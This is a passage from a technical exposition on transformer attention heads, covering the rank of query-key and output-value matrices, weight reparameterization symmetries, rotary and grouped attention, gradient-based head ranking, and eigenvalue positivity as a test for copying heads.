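The choice of matrix also matters, because the effective rank of $W_{QK}$ depends only on training, while that of a table of scores depends on both training and the text. Lee (2026), in *Compressible Softmax-Attended Language under Incompressible Attention*, measured both in five models. The texts were 256-token passages from Dickens, Darwin, Shakespeare, the King James Bible and Adam Smith. For each destination, Lee subtracted the mean score across all sources, which does not affect the softmax. The table gives the number of singular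 values needed for 90% of the variance in the median head.

| Model | $d_{head}$ | $W_{QK}$ | Scores on text |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 64 | 49 | 2 |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 64 | 38 | 8 |
| LLaMA-3.2-3B | 128 | 75 | 11 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 128 | 70 | 11 |
| Mistral-7B | 128 | 66 | 10 |

A companion paper, *On the Invariants of Softmax Attention* (2026), covers 16 models with up to 7 billion parameters. Lee found that the top 20 singular values of the centred scores held 98% of their variance at a length of 256 tokens, and 96% at 512 to 1,024. Lee also bounds the rank of these scores by $d_{head} + 1$, reasoning that subtracting the means can add one to the rank. This bound is correct, but it can be tightened to $d_{head}$, because centring multiplies the table of scores on the right by a fixed matrix, and multiplication never raises rank. *How Finite-Rank Bottlenecks Shape the Low-Rank Adaptation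 Landscape* (2026) likewise treats centring as removing a dimension on the source side.

One reason the weights and scores can differ is that real residual vectors do not spread evenly in all directions. The sum of the squared singular values of $W_{QK}$ is the average squared score for pairs of random vectors that do. Part of the concentration may also have little to do with matching content. In one LLaMA head, the first token of the text had an average centred score of about 6.1, compared with 1.5 for tokens attending to themselves. A single rank-one term can represent a source that gets a high score from every destination, however much variance that source accounts for. Lee's tables also include scores for later sources, which the causal mask hides from the model.

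### From scores to attention weights

A few components can hold most of the variance in the scores without reproducing the attention pattern. Lee kept only the top 10 components of the scores and compared the resulting attention weights with the originals. At the median destination, the absolute differences added up to 0.31–0.46, which means that 16–23% of the attention had moved to different tokens. With 40 components, about 3–7% had moved.

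Nor does the rank limit apply to the pattern itself. If all scores are 0, their table has rank 0, but the causal mask and softmax turn it into

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 & 0 \\ 1/2 & 1/2 & 0 \\ 1/3 & 1/3 & 1/3 \end{pmatrix}
$$

for three tokens, which has rank 3. Li and Yao (2026), in *Spectral Degeneration of Self-Attention under Isotropic Score Geometry*, found that the effective rank of GPT-2's score tables stayed moderate as texts grew to 471 tokens. For the attention patterns on texts of 1,024 tokens, the median stable rank was 1.18 and the median entropy-based rank was 314. One direction dominates these patterns, but there is a long tail of smaller ones that reaches well past the 64 dimensions of the head.

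### Whether the weights compress

Effective rank matters in practice because a model generating text stores the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and shorter vectors would save memory. Lee concludes from the flat spectrum of $W_{QK}$ that no fixed projection to fewer dimensions can work, and that compression has to adapt to each text.

The spectrum is flatter in some models than in others. Qasim, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *The Residual Stream Is All You Need*, applied the same 90% threshold to $W_{QK}$ and found averages of 21 of 64 dimensions in SmolLM2-135M, 20 of 64 in Qwen2.5-0.5B and 70 of 256 in Gemma 3 4B. These averages are around 30% of $d_{head}$, compared with 52% to 77% for Lee's medians. Yet when Qasim and colleagues cut the key and value projections of the two smaller models to 32 dimensions, which kept over 95% of the energy, at most 15% of the generated tokens still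 matched the originals. Token matching is a harsh test because one early change can alter every later token, but the predicted probabilities also changed drastically. Some of the damage may come from cutting the value projections, so the experiment does not test $W_{QK}$ alone.

A better test of Lee's conclusion comes from Sanyal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *SVD-Attention*. They kept the singular directions of $W_{QK}$ that mattered most on a small calibration set and discarded the rest for good. Their measure of importance multiplies a direction's singular value by how much tokens vary along it:

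$$
I_k = \sigma_k \sqrt{\text{var}_k^{\text{dest}} \, \text{var}_k^{\text{source}}}.
$$

Variation matters because if all sources have the same value along a direction, that direction adds the same amount to every score for a given destination, which doesn't change the softmax output.

Truncating heads in the last four layers of RoBERTa-base, a 12-layer encoder, kept an average of 29 of 64 directions per head and lowered the score on a question-answering test from 83.01 to 82.85 out of 100. The choice of layers mattered a great deal. On another dataset, the smaller model MiniLM scored 55.58 after truncation in the layers the method recommended, and 5.94 after truncation in the same number of other layers. Ranking directions by singular value alone worked poorly. In the middle layers of RoBERTa-base, it kept about ten more directions per head but scored 20.73, compared with 59.77 for the measure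 that included variation.

Fixed choices of dimensions also seem to transfer between texts. *RACE* (2026), a method for compressing queries and keys in models with rotary embeddings, selects its dimensions using one calibration dataset. Calibrating on a different dataset changed performance by less than 6% on most tasks.

Even so, Lee is probably right that different texts use different directions. In *Scaling Attention via Feature Sparsity* (2026), queries and keys pooled over many texts needed about 50–60 of 128 dimensions for 90% of the energy in Qwen3-0.6B, several times more than Lee's scores needed for a single text. A fixed projection has to cover all those texts, but it can still be much smaller than the head. *Loki* (2024) had already found low-dimensional keys in 11 models across three datasets. Lee's measurements therefore show that the singular values of $W_{QK}$ are not enough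 to choose a projection, but not that every projection has to change with the text.

On the output side, *ReasonCACHE* (2026) similarly found that the value vectors of most heads in a model's final layer used less than half of their dimensions at the 90% threshold. *Dimensional Collapse in Transformer Attention Outputs* (2025) measured the combined output of whole attention layers. Keeping 39.1% of its dimensions prevented over 99% of the increase in prediction loss that removing the output would cause, while MLP outputs needed 95.3%. The rank limit alone cannot explain the low figure for attention, because twelve heads with 64 dimensions each could fill all 768 dimensions of GPT-2 small's residual stream. The paper attributes it to overlap between the heads' write subspaces.

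### A second bottleneck in latent attention

Some newer models build a low-dimensional bottleneck into the architecture. In multi-head latent attention, which DeepSeek introduced with its V2 model, all heads in a layer compute their keys and values from one short vector $c_j$ per token. Leaving aside a normalization step and a separate pathway for position, the equations are

$$
c_j = W_D x_j, \qquad k_j = W_{UK}\, c_j, \qquad v_j = W_{UV}\, c_j,
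$$

where the heads share $W_D$ but each has its own $W_{UK}$ and $W_{UV}$. The two products become

$$
W_{QK} = W_Q^T W_{UK} W_D, \qquad W_{OV} = W_O W_{UV} W_D.
$$

The model stores $c_j$ instead of every head's keys and values. This doesn't necessarily lower any single head's rank, since $c_j$ is usually longer than $d_{head}$, but it restricts the heads jointly because they all read the source through the rows of the same $W_D$.

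S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a 24-layer model of this kind with 114 million parameters, a 512-dimensional residual stream and a 128-dimensional bottleneck. Eight ordinary 64-dimensional heads could together read values from all 512 dimensions, but the keys and values in this model share at most 128, apart from position. On average, 58.8 of the 128 singular values of $W_D$ (46%) held 99% of its energy. The number ranged from 44 to 88 across layers, and the average fell to 17 at a 90% threshold.

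S and colleagues call the bottleneck over-provisioned. That may be true, but they measured weights and never removed the supposedly spare dimensions to see what happened. The truncation results above are a reason for caution. S and colleagues also studied a single small model, which they had fine-tuned on simple children's stories.

### Computing with the factors

Low rank makes expanded circuits manageable. The expanded OV circuit of a GPT-2 small head would take about 10 gigabytes to store at four bytes per entry. But it factors as $AB$, with

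$$
A = W_U W_O \quad (50{,}257 \times 64), \qquad B = W_V W_E \quad (64 \times 50{,}257),
$$

and the factors have only 6.4 million entries between them. Elhage and colleagues recommend splitting a long product at its narrowest point in this way and never multiplying it out.

By the identity introduced earlier, $AB$ has the same nonzero eigenvalues as the 64 by 64 matrix $BA$. The identity holds because if $v$ is an eigenvector of $AB$ with nonzero eigenvalue $\lambda$, then multiplying $ABv = \lambda v$ on the left by $B$ gives $BA(Bv) = \lambda (Bv)$. The vector $Bv$ is nonzero because $ABv = \lambda v$ is nonzero, so $\lambda$ is also an eigenvalue of $BA$. The same argument with $A$ and $B$ swapped proves the converse.

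The Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of squared entries, depends on singular values and so needs a different shortcut:

$$
\|AB\|_F^2 = \text{tr}\big( (A^T A)(B B^T) \big),
$$

which again needs only 64 by 64 matrices.

The diagram that Elhage and colleagues had to correct used Frobenius norms to measure how strongly a head in one layer feeds into a head in the next. For the later head's keys, they meant to compute the norm of $W_Q^T W_K W_O W_V$, where $W_Q$ and $W_K$ belong to the later head and $W_O$ and $W_V$ to the earlier one. Their software reordered the product and computed, for instance, the norm of $W_K W_O W_V W_Q^T$. A small case shows the damage. Let

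$$
W_Q = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
W_K = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
W_O = \begin{pmatrix} 0 \\ 1 \end{pmatrix}, \quad
W_V = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The later head's key reads exactly what the earlier head writes, and the correct norm is 1, but the reordered product is 0 because $W_V W_Q^T = 0$. The faulty measure therefore registered a connection only if the later head's query also read from the directions the earlier head's values came from.

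Induction heads meet that extra condition. An induction head looks for an earlier occurrence of the current token and copies the token that followed it. It finds the match by comparing its query with information that an earlier head has moved forward by one position, and both concern token identity. The faulty diagram therefore showed this connection strongly and hid most others. In the corrected version, the connection was just as important, but two of the induction heads also relied on a head that attends to the last several tokens. Elhage and colleagues acknowledged that the heads in their two-layer model interacted more than they had first reported.

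## Which changes to the weights leave a head unchanged

Many different sets of weights give the same head. For example, doubling every entry of $W_Q$ and halving every entry of $W_K$ changes every query and key but no attention score. Many other changes also leave the head unchanged, and together they limit which numbers in its weights are meaningful on their own.

### The two invariances

Let $A$ be any invertible $d_{head}$ by $d_{head}$ matrix, and write $A^{-T}$ for the transpose of its inverse. If we replace $W_Q$ with $A W_Q$ and $W_K$ with $A^{-T} W_K$, their product becomes

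$$
(A W_Q)^T (A^{-T} W_K) = W_Q^T (A^T A^{-T}) W_K = W_Q^T W_K = W_{QK}.
$$

Without biases, the scores depend on these weights only through $W_{QK}$, so every score on every text stays the same. On the output side, let $B$ be another invertible matrix, and replace $W_V$ with $B W_V$ and $W_O$ with $W_O B^{-1}$. Then

$$
(W_O B^{-1})(B W_V) = W_O W_V = W_{OV}.
$$

We can choose $A$ and $B$ independently for each head. Morrow (2026) proves both invariances in *Multi-Head Self Attention is a Parameter Identification Mechanism* and notes that the query and key biases must change with their matrices, to $A b_Q$ and $A^{-T} b_K$.

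Take a head with $d_{head} = 2$, a query $(1, 2)$ and a key $(3, 1)$. Their dot product is $3 + 2 = 5$. With

$$
A = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 1 \\ 0 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad A^{-T} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 0 \\ -1 & 1 \end{pmatrix},
$$

the query becomes $(3, 2)$ and the key becomes $(3, -2)$, so the dot product is $9 - 4 = 5$. The second coordinate used to raise the score and now lowers it, although the head behaves as before. It therefore makes no sense to ask what the 17th coordinate of a query represents, or how much of a score it accounts for. The same goes for single coordinates of keys and values.

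By contrast, an entry of $W_{OV}$ has a fixed meaning once we fix the coordinates of the residual stream. It is the amount that one coordinate of the source adds to one coordinate of the head's output. The head's read and write subspaces also stay the same, because the rows of $A W_Q$ span the same space as the rows of $W_Q$.

If the matrices have full rank, two factorizations of the same product can differ only by an invertible matrix. Suppose $W_O W_V = W_O' W_V'$. The columns of $W_O$ and of $W_O'$ both span the column space of this product, so $W_O' = W_O B^{-1}$ for some invertible $B$. Substituting gives $W_O W_V = W_O B^{-1} W_V'$. The columns of $W_O$ are independent, so we can cancel $W_O$ on the left to get $W_V' = B W_V$.

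### Counting the freedom

In GPT-2 small, $A$ has $64^2 = 4{,}096$ entries, and all of them can vary independently near the identity. The pair $W_O$ and $W_V$ has the same amount of freedom, so $W_{OV}$ has

$$
2 \cdot 64 \cdot 768 - 64^2 = 98{,}304 - 4{,}096 = 94{,}208
$$

real degrees of freedom, and so does $W_{QK}$. Morrow's general formula is $2 d_{head} d_{model} - d_{head}^2$, which makes the redundant share $d_{head} / (2 d_{model})$. With 12 heads that split $d_{model}$ evenly, this is 1/24, or about 4%, whereas a single head of full width would waste half of its parameters. Morrow suggests that this may be part of why multiple heads work well. That is hard to test, since changing the number of heads also changes the rank of each one.

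Across all 144 heads and both pairs of matrices, this freedom has 1,179,648 dimensions, about 1% of the model's parameter count. It can still change every coordinate of every query, key and value.

### What the softmax ignores

The softmax depends only on differences between scores for the same destination, so adding a term that depends only on the destination does not change the attention weights. Unlike the changes by $A$, adding such a term does change the scores themselves, so the head's behavior does not fully determine its raw scores.

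Biases produce terms of this kind. Leaving out the constant divisor, the score with biases is

$$
(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T (W_K x_j + b_K) = x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j + b_Q^T W_K x_j + x_i^T W_Q^T b_K + b_Q^T b_K.
$$

The last two terms are the only ones that contain $b_K$, and they cancel because they do not involve the source $j$. The key bias therefore has no effect. *Role of Bias Terms in Dot-Product Attention* (Namazifar, Hazarika and Hakkani-Tür, 2023) proves this and confirms it in experiments. This makes another 9,216 parameters in GPT-2 small redundant. The query bias does matter, because its term $b_Q^T W_K x_j$ raises or lowers each source's score by the same amount for every destination.

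### Rotary embeddings

Many newer models leave much less freedom on the query-key side. With rotary embeddings, a rotation $R_{j-i}$ that depends on the distance between the tokens comes between the query and the key:

$$
s_{ij} \propto x_i^T W_Q^T R_{j-i} W_K x_j.
$$

A change to the weights must now preserve the score at every distance. At distance 0 the rotation is the identity, which again forces the partner of $A$ to be $A^{-T}$. At other distances we need $A^T R_{j-i} A^{-T} = R_{j-i}$, which holds only if $A$ commutes with all the rotations.

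The rotations split the coordinates of a query or key into pairs and turn each pair at its own rate, or frequency. If the frequencies are all different, $A$ cannot mix pairs, since it would be combining things that turn at different speeds. Within a pair, it can only rotate and rescale, so each of its blocks has the form

$$
\begin{pmatrix} a & -b \\ b & a \end{pmatrix}.
$$

That leaves two free numbers per pair. For $d_{head} = 128$, the 16,384 degrees of freedom fall to 128. Yao, Li and Liu (2026) give a full proof in *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* and point out that pairs with equal frequencies can mix, which gives two such pairs 8 free numbers instead of 4.

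Rotary embeddings rotate each pair of query or key coordinates at a given frequency, which distinguishes the pairs from one another, but the two axes within a pair are still arbitrary. The key bias can also now affect the attention pattern, because its term in the score becomes $(W_Q x_i + b_Q)^T R_{j-i}\, b_K$, which varies with the source's position and so does not cancel. The value and output weights can still be changed in all the same ways because the rotations do not act on them.

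### Shared keys and values

In grouped-query attention, several heads have their own query and output matrices but share one key matrix and one value matrix, which saves memory when the model generates text. Changing the shared $W_K$ to $A^{-T} W_K$ affects every head in the group, so all of their query matrices have to change by the same $A$ to leave the heads unchanged. Likewise, if we change the shared value matrix by $B$, all of their output matrices have to compensate for the same $B$. The group's coordinates are still arbitrary, but we can compare them between its heads because, for example, the 17th value coordinate is the same quantity for all of them.

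Llama-2-70B has 64 query heads per layer, in 8 groups, with $d_{head} = 128$, and uses rotary embeddings. The grouping and the rotary embeddings each reduce the freedom to change the weights without changing a head, and the two reductions multiply. The table gives the degrees of freedom in one layer of that size.

| Design | Queries and keys | Values and outputs |
|---|---|---|
| Separate keys and values, no rotary | 1,048,576 | 1,048,576 |
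| Rotary only | 8,192 | 1,048,576 |
| Grouped only | 131,072 | 131,072 |
| Both | 1,024 | 131,072 |

Morrow's figure of 131,072 for Llama-2-70B's queries and keys accounts for the grouping but not the rotations. The right figure is 1,024. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (van Nierop, 2024) also omits the rotary embeddings in its count of 201 million redundant dimensions for the original 65-billion-parameter LLaMA. Including them reduces the count to about 118 million.

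Some models also normalize each query and key before taking the dot product. *QK-Normed MLA* (2026) gives the usual formula, which divides each vector by the root mean square of its entries and multiplies each coordinate by a learned gain. Rescaling $W_Q$ alone then has no effect, because the division removes it. But an $A$ that stretches some directions more than others can change the head, because it changes the divisor by different amounts for different tokens. If the gains are unequal, most rotations change the head too.

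### Changing the basis of the residual stream

So far the residual vectors have stayed the same. We could instead describe all of them in new coordinates, replacing each $x$ with $R x$ for an invertible $d_{model}$ by $d_{model}$ matrix $R$ (no relation to the rotary $R_{j-i}$). Every matrix that reads from the stream then needs a factor of $R^{-1}$ on its right, and every matrix that writes to it needs a factor of $R$ on its left. The two products become

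$$
W_{QK} \to R^{-T} W_{QK} R^{-1}, \qquad W_{OV} \to R\, W_{OV} R^{-1}.
$$

Applying $R$ to the residual stream changes a head's query-key and output-value products, unlike a change inside the head. The same $R$ must also be used in every layer, because all the layers add to one stream. François and Ravera (2026), in *Toward Manifest Relationality in Transformers via Symmetry Reduction*, therefore treat the two kinds of change separately. They allow only rotations on the query-key side of a head because they apply the same matrix to both queries and keys. Applying $A$ to one and $A^{-T}$ to the other removes this restriction.

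Normalization limits the choice of $R$. Many newer models use RMSNorm, which divides a vector by its root mean square without first subtracting the mean. A rotation (here including reflections) preserves a vector's length, so rotating before or after the division gives the same result, as *Privacy from Symmetry* (2026) proves for a version with a single gain. Apart from uniform rescaling, other invertible matrices fail because they stretch some vectors more than others.

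Layer normalization also subtracts the mean, which singles out the direction where all coordinates are equal. When *KroQuant* (2026) applied a random rotation to 64-dimensional vectors, rotating before or after RMSNorm gave results that agreed to within 0.000002, while the results for layer normalization differed by up to 0.92. Only rotations that keep the equal-coordinate direction fixed give the same result before or after layer normalization. In GPT-2 small, these rotations form a family of 293,761 dimensions, which brings van Nierop's total for the model to 1,473,409.

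Learned gains restrict the allowed rotations because they act on individual coordinates. *Signed-Permutation Coordinate Transport for RMSNorm Transformers* (2026) shows that if the gains must stay separate coordinate-wise factors, the only changes generally left are reordering coordinates and flipping their signs. Folding the gains into the next weight matrices first allows the other rotations again. For GPT-2, this means storing the embedding and unembedding separately, since only the unembedding absorbs a gain.

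### Eigenvalues and singular values

Changing the weights by $A$ and $B$ does not affect the query-key and output-value products, so their eigenvalues and singular values also stay the same. A change of basis in the residual stream can change some of these values while preserving others.

The eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ survive any invertible $R$. If $W_{OV} v = \lambda v$, then

$$
(R\, W_{OV} R^{-1})(R v) = R\, W_{OV} v = \lambda (R v),
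$$

so the eigenvector moves to $Rv$ and keeps its eigenvalue. This works because $W_{OV}$ maps the residual stream to itself, and input and output change coordinates together. $W_{QK}$ is a bilinear form and has $R^{-T}$ on its left instead of $R$. For a rotation, $R^{-T} = R$, so the two rules coincide and the eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ survive too. For other matrices they generally do not.

The matrix $M$ from earlier, with eigenvalues 3 and $-1$, shows the difference. Let $R$ halve the second coordinate:

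$$
M = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 2 \\ 2 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
R M R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 1 & 1 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad
R^{-T} M R^{-1} = \begin{pmatrix} 1 & 4 \\ 4 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

If $M$ is an OV matrix, the second matrix replaces it. The eigenvalues are still 3 and $-1$, but the singular values change from 3 and 1 to about 4.30 and 0.70. If $M$ is a QK matrix, the third matrix replaces it, and the eigenvalues change to about 6.77 and $-1.77$.

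The signs in the last case follow from Sylvester's law of inertia. Any invertible $R$ preserves the numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues of a symmetric form. O'Desky's finding that the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$ has equal numbers of positive and negative eigenvalues therefore does not depend on the coordinates of the residual stream, though the sizes of those eigenvalues do.

| Quantity | Change inside a head | Rotation of the stream | Any invertible change of the stream |
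|---|---|---|---|
| Single coordinates of queries, keys and values | changes | same | same |
| Eigenvalues of $W_{OV}$ | same | same | same |
| Eigenvalues of $W_{QK}$ | same | same | changes |
| Singular values of $W_{OV}$ and $W_{QK}$ | same | same | changes |
| Entries of the expanded circuits | same | same | same |

The expanded circuits stay the same under all of these changes because the embedding and unembedding absorb $R$ at either end. Folding normalization gains into $W_{OV}$ multiplies the matrix only on the right, so it is not a change of basis and can change the eigenvalues. Comparisons between heads should therefore treat the gains consistently.

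### Methods that read raw weights or gradients

Methods that measure angles or lengths inside a head can give different answers for equivalent models. The keys $(1, 0)$ and $(1, 1)$ have a cosine similarity of 0.71. If $A^{-T}$ multiplies the second coordinate by 10, it drops to 0.10, while every attention score stays the same. Yao and colleagues raise this against KeyDiff, a method that saves memory by discarding stored keys according to their cosine similarity. They do not dispute that it works, only that the geometry explains why. Rotary embeddings don't help, because $A$ can still scale different pairs by different amounts. Yao and colleagues propose comparing two keys by the average squared difference between the scores they receive,

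$$
d(k_1, k_2)^2 = \mathbb{E}_q\big[ (q^T k_1 - q^T k_2)^2 \big],
$$

which depends only on scores and so is the same for all equivalent weights.

Gradients have a similar problem. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Gradients*, tested the common practice of ranking heads by the size of the loss gradient with respect to their weights. Multiplying $W_Q$ by $c$ and $W_K$ by $1/c$ divides the gradient for $W_Q$ by $c$ and multiplies the one for $W_K$ by $c$. If their squared sizes were $a$ and $b$, the head's combined score becomes

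$$
S(c)^2 = \frac{a}{c^2} + b c^2.
$$

This score has no upper limit as long as $a$ and $b$ are not zero. Since each head also has its own $c$, one can raise the heads' scores one at a time to produce any ranking without changing any predictions.

Kim rescaled heads in this way, or rescaled $W_V$ and $W_O$ instead, in 66 tests on single layers of text classifiers. No predicted label changed, but in the median test only one of the three top-ranked heads stayed in the top three. In 14 further tests, Kim removed the lowest-ranked 15% of heads from whole models. The most extreme result came from a sentiment classifier based on ELECTRA, an encoder model. The rankings before and after rescaling differed on just 4 of the 22 heads to remove, yet the model pruned using the original weights scored 50.92%, close to chance, while the one pruned using the rescaled weights scored 94.84%. Ranking heads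 by the original weights was therefore no safer than ranking them by the rescaled ones.

These rescalings were deliberate, and trained models are usually less unbalanced. In eight public models, Kim needed factors of only 0.837 to 1.077 to give paired matrices equal norms. In another 324 tests, mild rescaling left an average of 79% of the top three heads in place, and strong rescaling left 51%. But even a mild change produced a gap of nearly 18 percentage points between pruned versions of one classifier.

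Kim also tried three remedies. The first removes each head and measures the effect on the model's output. The second multiplies the size of each gradient by the size of the matrix it belongs to, so that $c$ cancels. The third gives the paired matrices equal norms before computing gradients. All three chose the same top heads before and after rescaling in all 66 tests. The second and third correct only for scaling, and a general $A$ could still change their results, so Kim derives another score from the gradient with respect to the product, which no invertible $A$ can affect. Some models lost accuracy after balanced pruning too, so a stable ranking can still be a bad one.

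Training favours some sets of equivalent weights over others. One reason is weight decay, a common penalty on the sum of squared weights. Rotations inside a head leave this penalty unchanged, but other changes do not, as Bento and Seabra (2026) point out in *Gauge Quant*. The optimizer matters too. In small character-level models that Morrow trained on Shakespeare, plain gradient descent kept $W_Q W_Q^T - W_K W_K^T$ nearly constant, as theory predicts, while AdamW, a standard optimizer for language models, did not. *Same Function, Different Trajectory* (2026) finds that no standard optimizer treats equivalent weights alike, so two models that start out identical in function can diverge during training.

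The coordinates of a trained head may therefore hold some information about how it was trained. Yao and colleagues accept this, but argue that anyone who reads more into such a pattern should first show that it recurs across random seeds and training runs.

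## Eigenvalues as a test for heads that copy

The eigenvalues of a head's OV matrix stay the same under any change of basis, so they are a natural candidate for summarizing the head in one number. Elhage and colleagues used them to look for copying, in which a head raises the logit of the token it attends to. They had found a lot of copying among the largest entries of the expanded OV circuits, but each head has 2.5 billion entries, too many to read.

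### Sets of tokens that raise their own logits

The expanded OV circuit is the matrix $M = W_U W_{OV} W_E$. If the destination attends to several tokens with weights $v$, the head adds $Mv$ to the logits. When $v$ is an eigenvector with a positive eigenvalue $\lambda$, $Mv = \lambda v$, so the head raises the logits of those same tokens in proportion to their weights.

Suppose the vocabulary consists of "cat" and "Cat", and

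$$
M = \begin{pmatrix} 2 & 1 \\ 1 & 2 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

Attending to either "cat" or "Cat" raises that spelling's own logit by 2 and the other's by 1. One eigenvector is $(1, 1)$, with eigenvalue 3, because each spelling raises the other's logit as well as its own. The other is $(1, -1)$, with eigenvalue 1, because each spelling raises its own logit by 1 more than the other's.

In a real model, an eigenvector usually gives positive weights to some tokens and negative weights to others. Elhage and colleagues suggest thinking of these as two opposed sets, such as singular and plural words. With a positive eigenvalue, attending to a member of one set tends to raise that set's logits and lower the other's. A negative eigenvalue reverses this. A complex pair of eigenvalues turns one combination of tokens into another, as a rotation would.

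### Eigenvalue positivity

To combine the eigenvalues into a single score, Elhage and colleagues divide their sum by the sum of their absolute values:

$$
\frac{\sum_k \lambda_k}{\sum_k |\lambda_k|}.
$$

Complex eigenvalues of a real matrix come in pairs $a \pm bi$. Their imaginary parts cancel in the numerator, but each eigenvalue adds $\sqrt{a^2 + b^2}$ to the denominator, so rotation brings the score closer to zero. The score runs from $-1$ to 1, and reaches 1 only if every nonzero eigenvalue is real and positive. Eigenvalues of 9 and $-1$ give 0.8, even though only half of them are positive, because larger eigenvalues count for more. The score doesn't measure how strongly a head copies, since multiplying $W_{OV}$ by 0.001 leaves it unchanged.

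In GPT-2 small, $M$ has at most 64 nonzero eigenvalues. Reordering the product as before, we can get them from the 64 by 64 matrix

$$
W_V \,(W_E W_U)\, W_O.
$$

The 768 by 768 matrix in brackets is the same for every head, so we need to compute it only once.

A head with random weights should score near zero. If the entries of $W_O$ are as likely to be positive as negative, then $W_O$ and $-W_O$ are equally likely, and switching between them reverses the sign of every eigenvalue. Elhage and colleagues compare this case to Ginibre matrices, which are square matrices of independent Gaussian entries whose eigenvalues are balanced around zero. An OV circuit is a product of several matrices, but they found much the same distribution in these circuits in their randomly initialized models.

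We can also estimate how far from zero a random head's score would be. For a 64 by 64 Ginibre matrix whose entries have standard deviation 1, the trace has a standard deviation of 8, while the absolute values of the eigenvalues add up to about 340. Nearly all such matrices therefore score within about 0.05 of zero. A score of 0.9 is very unlikely to arise by chance, but so is a score of 0.3, so comparing heads with random matrices doesn't settle whether a head that scores 0.3 should be called a copying head.

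### Ten of twelve heads

Elhage and colleagues found that, by this measure, 10 of the 12 heads in a one-layer attention-only model were copying to a significant degree. This result agreed with their reading of the expanded weights, but they presented it as conditional on trusting the eigenvalues as a summary.

They hesitated partly because it was unclear what counts as copying. In slightly larger models, they often saw heads that pick up a mix of gender, number and tense from nearby words, which helps the model choose pronouns and conjugate verbs. These heads don't reproduce individual tokens, but they do seem to copy something. An eigenvalue test can detect this because an eigenvector may represent a broad set of words, while a test of single tokens may miss it.

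### The induction-head test

The two-layer model offered a more demanding test. If induction heads copy the token that followed an earlier occurrence of the current token, their OV circuits should copy, and their attention scores should be high when the token before the source matches the current token.

The second condition concerns only one part of the score. A previous-token head in the first layer writes information about token $j-1$ into the residual stream of token $j$. The induction head's key at $j$ then reads this information, which contributes

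$$
t_i^T \big( W_E^T\, W_{QK}\, W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}\, W_E \big)\, t_{j-1}
$$

to the score, multiplied by the weight with which $j$ attends to $j-1$. Here $W_{QK}$ belongs to the induction head and $W_{OV}^{\text{prev}}$ to the previous-token head. The matrix in brackets has a row for each possible current token and a column for each possible token before the source. If its diagonal entries are large and positive, the head matches identical tokens.

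Elhage and colleagues computed eigenvalue positivity for this matrix and for the OV circuit, and plotted every head by its two scores. All the induction heads fell in the extreme corner where both are high.

They also considered whether the test was circular, since they had first noticed these heads because the heads' keys drew strongly on the previous-token head, and the test uses the same connection. They answered that a strong connection need not be a positive one, and that nothing in the selection favoured positive OV circuits. This seems right, because they had measured the connection with a Frobenius norm, and replacing $W_K$ with $-W_K$ reverses the sign of every eigenvalue of the term without changing the norm. The bug in their composition diagram doesn't weaken the argument, because the norm of the wrongly ordered product doesn't depend on sign either.

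Besides the eigenvalues, there is evidence for the mechanism from repeated sequences of random tokens, where the same heads found the right tokens even though ordinary statistics about language are no help. But the test's support for the statistic comes from a few heads in one small model.

### A perfect score without copying

All copying matrices should have positive eigenvalues, but the converse fails. Consider a two-token vocabulary and the expanded OV circuit

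$$
M = \begin{pmatrix} -1 & -6 \\ 1 & 4 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The trace is 3 and the determinant is 2, so the eigenvalues are 1 and 2 and the positivity is 1. But attending to the first token lowers that token's logit by 1 and raises the second token's by 1. Attending to the second token lowers the first token's logit by 6 and raises the second token's by 4, so the head promotes the second token whichever one it attends to.

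The eigenvectors are $(3, -1)$ and $(2, -1)$, which are only about 8 degrees apart. The first token is their difference:

$$
\begin{pmatrix} 1 \\ 0 \end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix} 3 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix} - \begin{pmatrix} 2 \\ -1 \end{pmatrix}.
$$

The head multiplies the first of these vectors by 1 and the second by 2, which gives $(3, -1) - (4, -2) = (-1, 1)$. Both eigenvalues are positive, but the result points away from the token because the subtracted vector grew and the other did not.

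If the eigenvectors are perpendicular and all the eigenvalues $\lambda_k$ are positive, a token can't lower its own logit. We can write the token as $\sum_k c_k v_k$ with perpendicular unit eigenvectors $v_k$, so its effect on its own logit is $\sum_k \lambda_k c_k^2$, which is never negative. Symmetric matrices always have a full set of perpendicular eigenvectors, but we have no particular reason to expect an OV circuit to be symmetric.

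Almost any head partly reverses some inputs. O'Desky's theorem about the symmetric part of $W_{QK}$ also applies to $W_{OV}$, because it requires only a product of two matrices with the right shapes. For almost every choice of $W_O$ and $W_V$ with GPT-2 small's dimensions, the symmetric part of $W_{OV}$ has 64 positive and 64 negative eigenvalues. Some residual vector $x$ therefore satisfies $x^T W_{OV}\, x < 0$, so the head's output points partly against its input. This may matter little in practice, since the negative eigenvalues can be tiny and there may be no token near the corresponding eigenvectors.

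The numerator of the score equals the trace, which is the sum of each token's effect on its own logit. A positive score therefore guarantees that tokens raise their own logits on average, which Elhage and colleagues call "copying on average". In the example, the two effects are $-1$ and 4, which average to 1.5. In a vocabulary of 50,257 tokens, this average weights rare and common tokens equally, and a few large effects can outweigh many small ones.

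Softmax causes a separate problem because adding the same amount to every logit doesn't change its output. If every entry of $M$ is 1, its only nonzero eigenvalue is positive, so it scores 1, but the head raises all logits equally and doesn't change the model's predictions. Subtracting each column's mean from its entries removes this shift and should be done before any of these tests.

### Other ways to score copying

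Elhage and colleagues also looked at the diagonal of the expanded circuit. One can count the tokens that raise their own logit, or those that raise it more than any other token's. A looser version of the second count includes tokens whose own logit is among the $k$ they raise most, which allows for variants with a capital letter or a leading space. All of these measures suggested copying in their one-layer model, but they can give conflicting results.

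| OV circuit | Eigenvalues | Positivity | Tokens that raise their own logit | Tokens that raise their own logit most |
|---|---|---|---|---|
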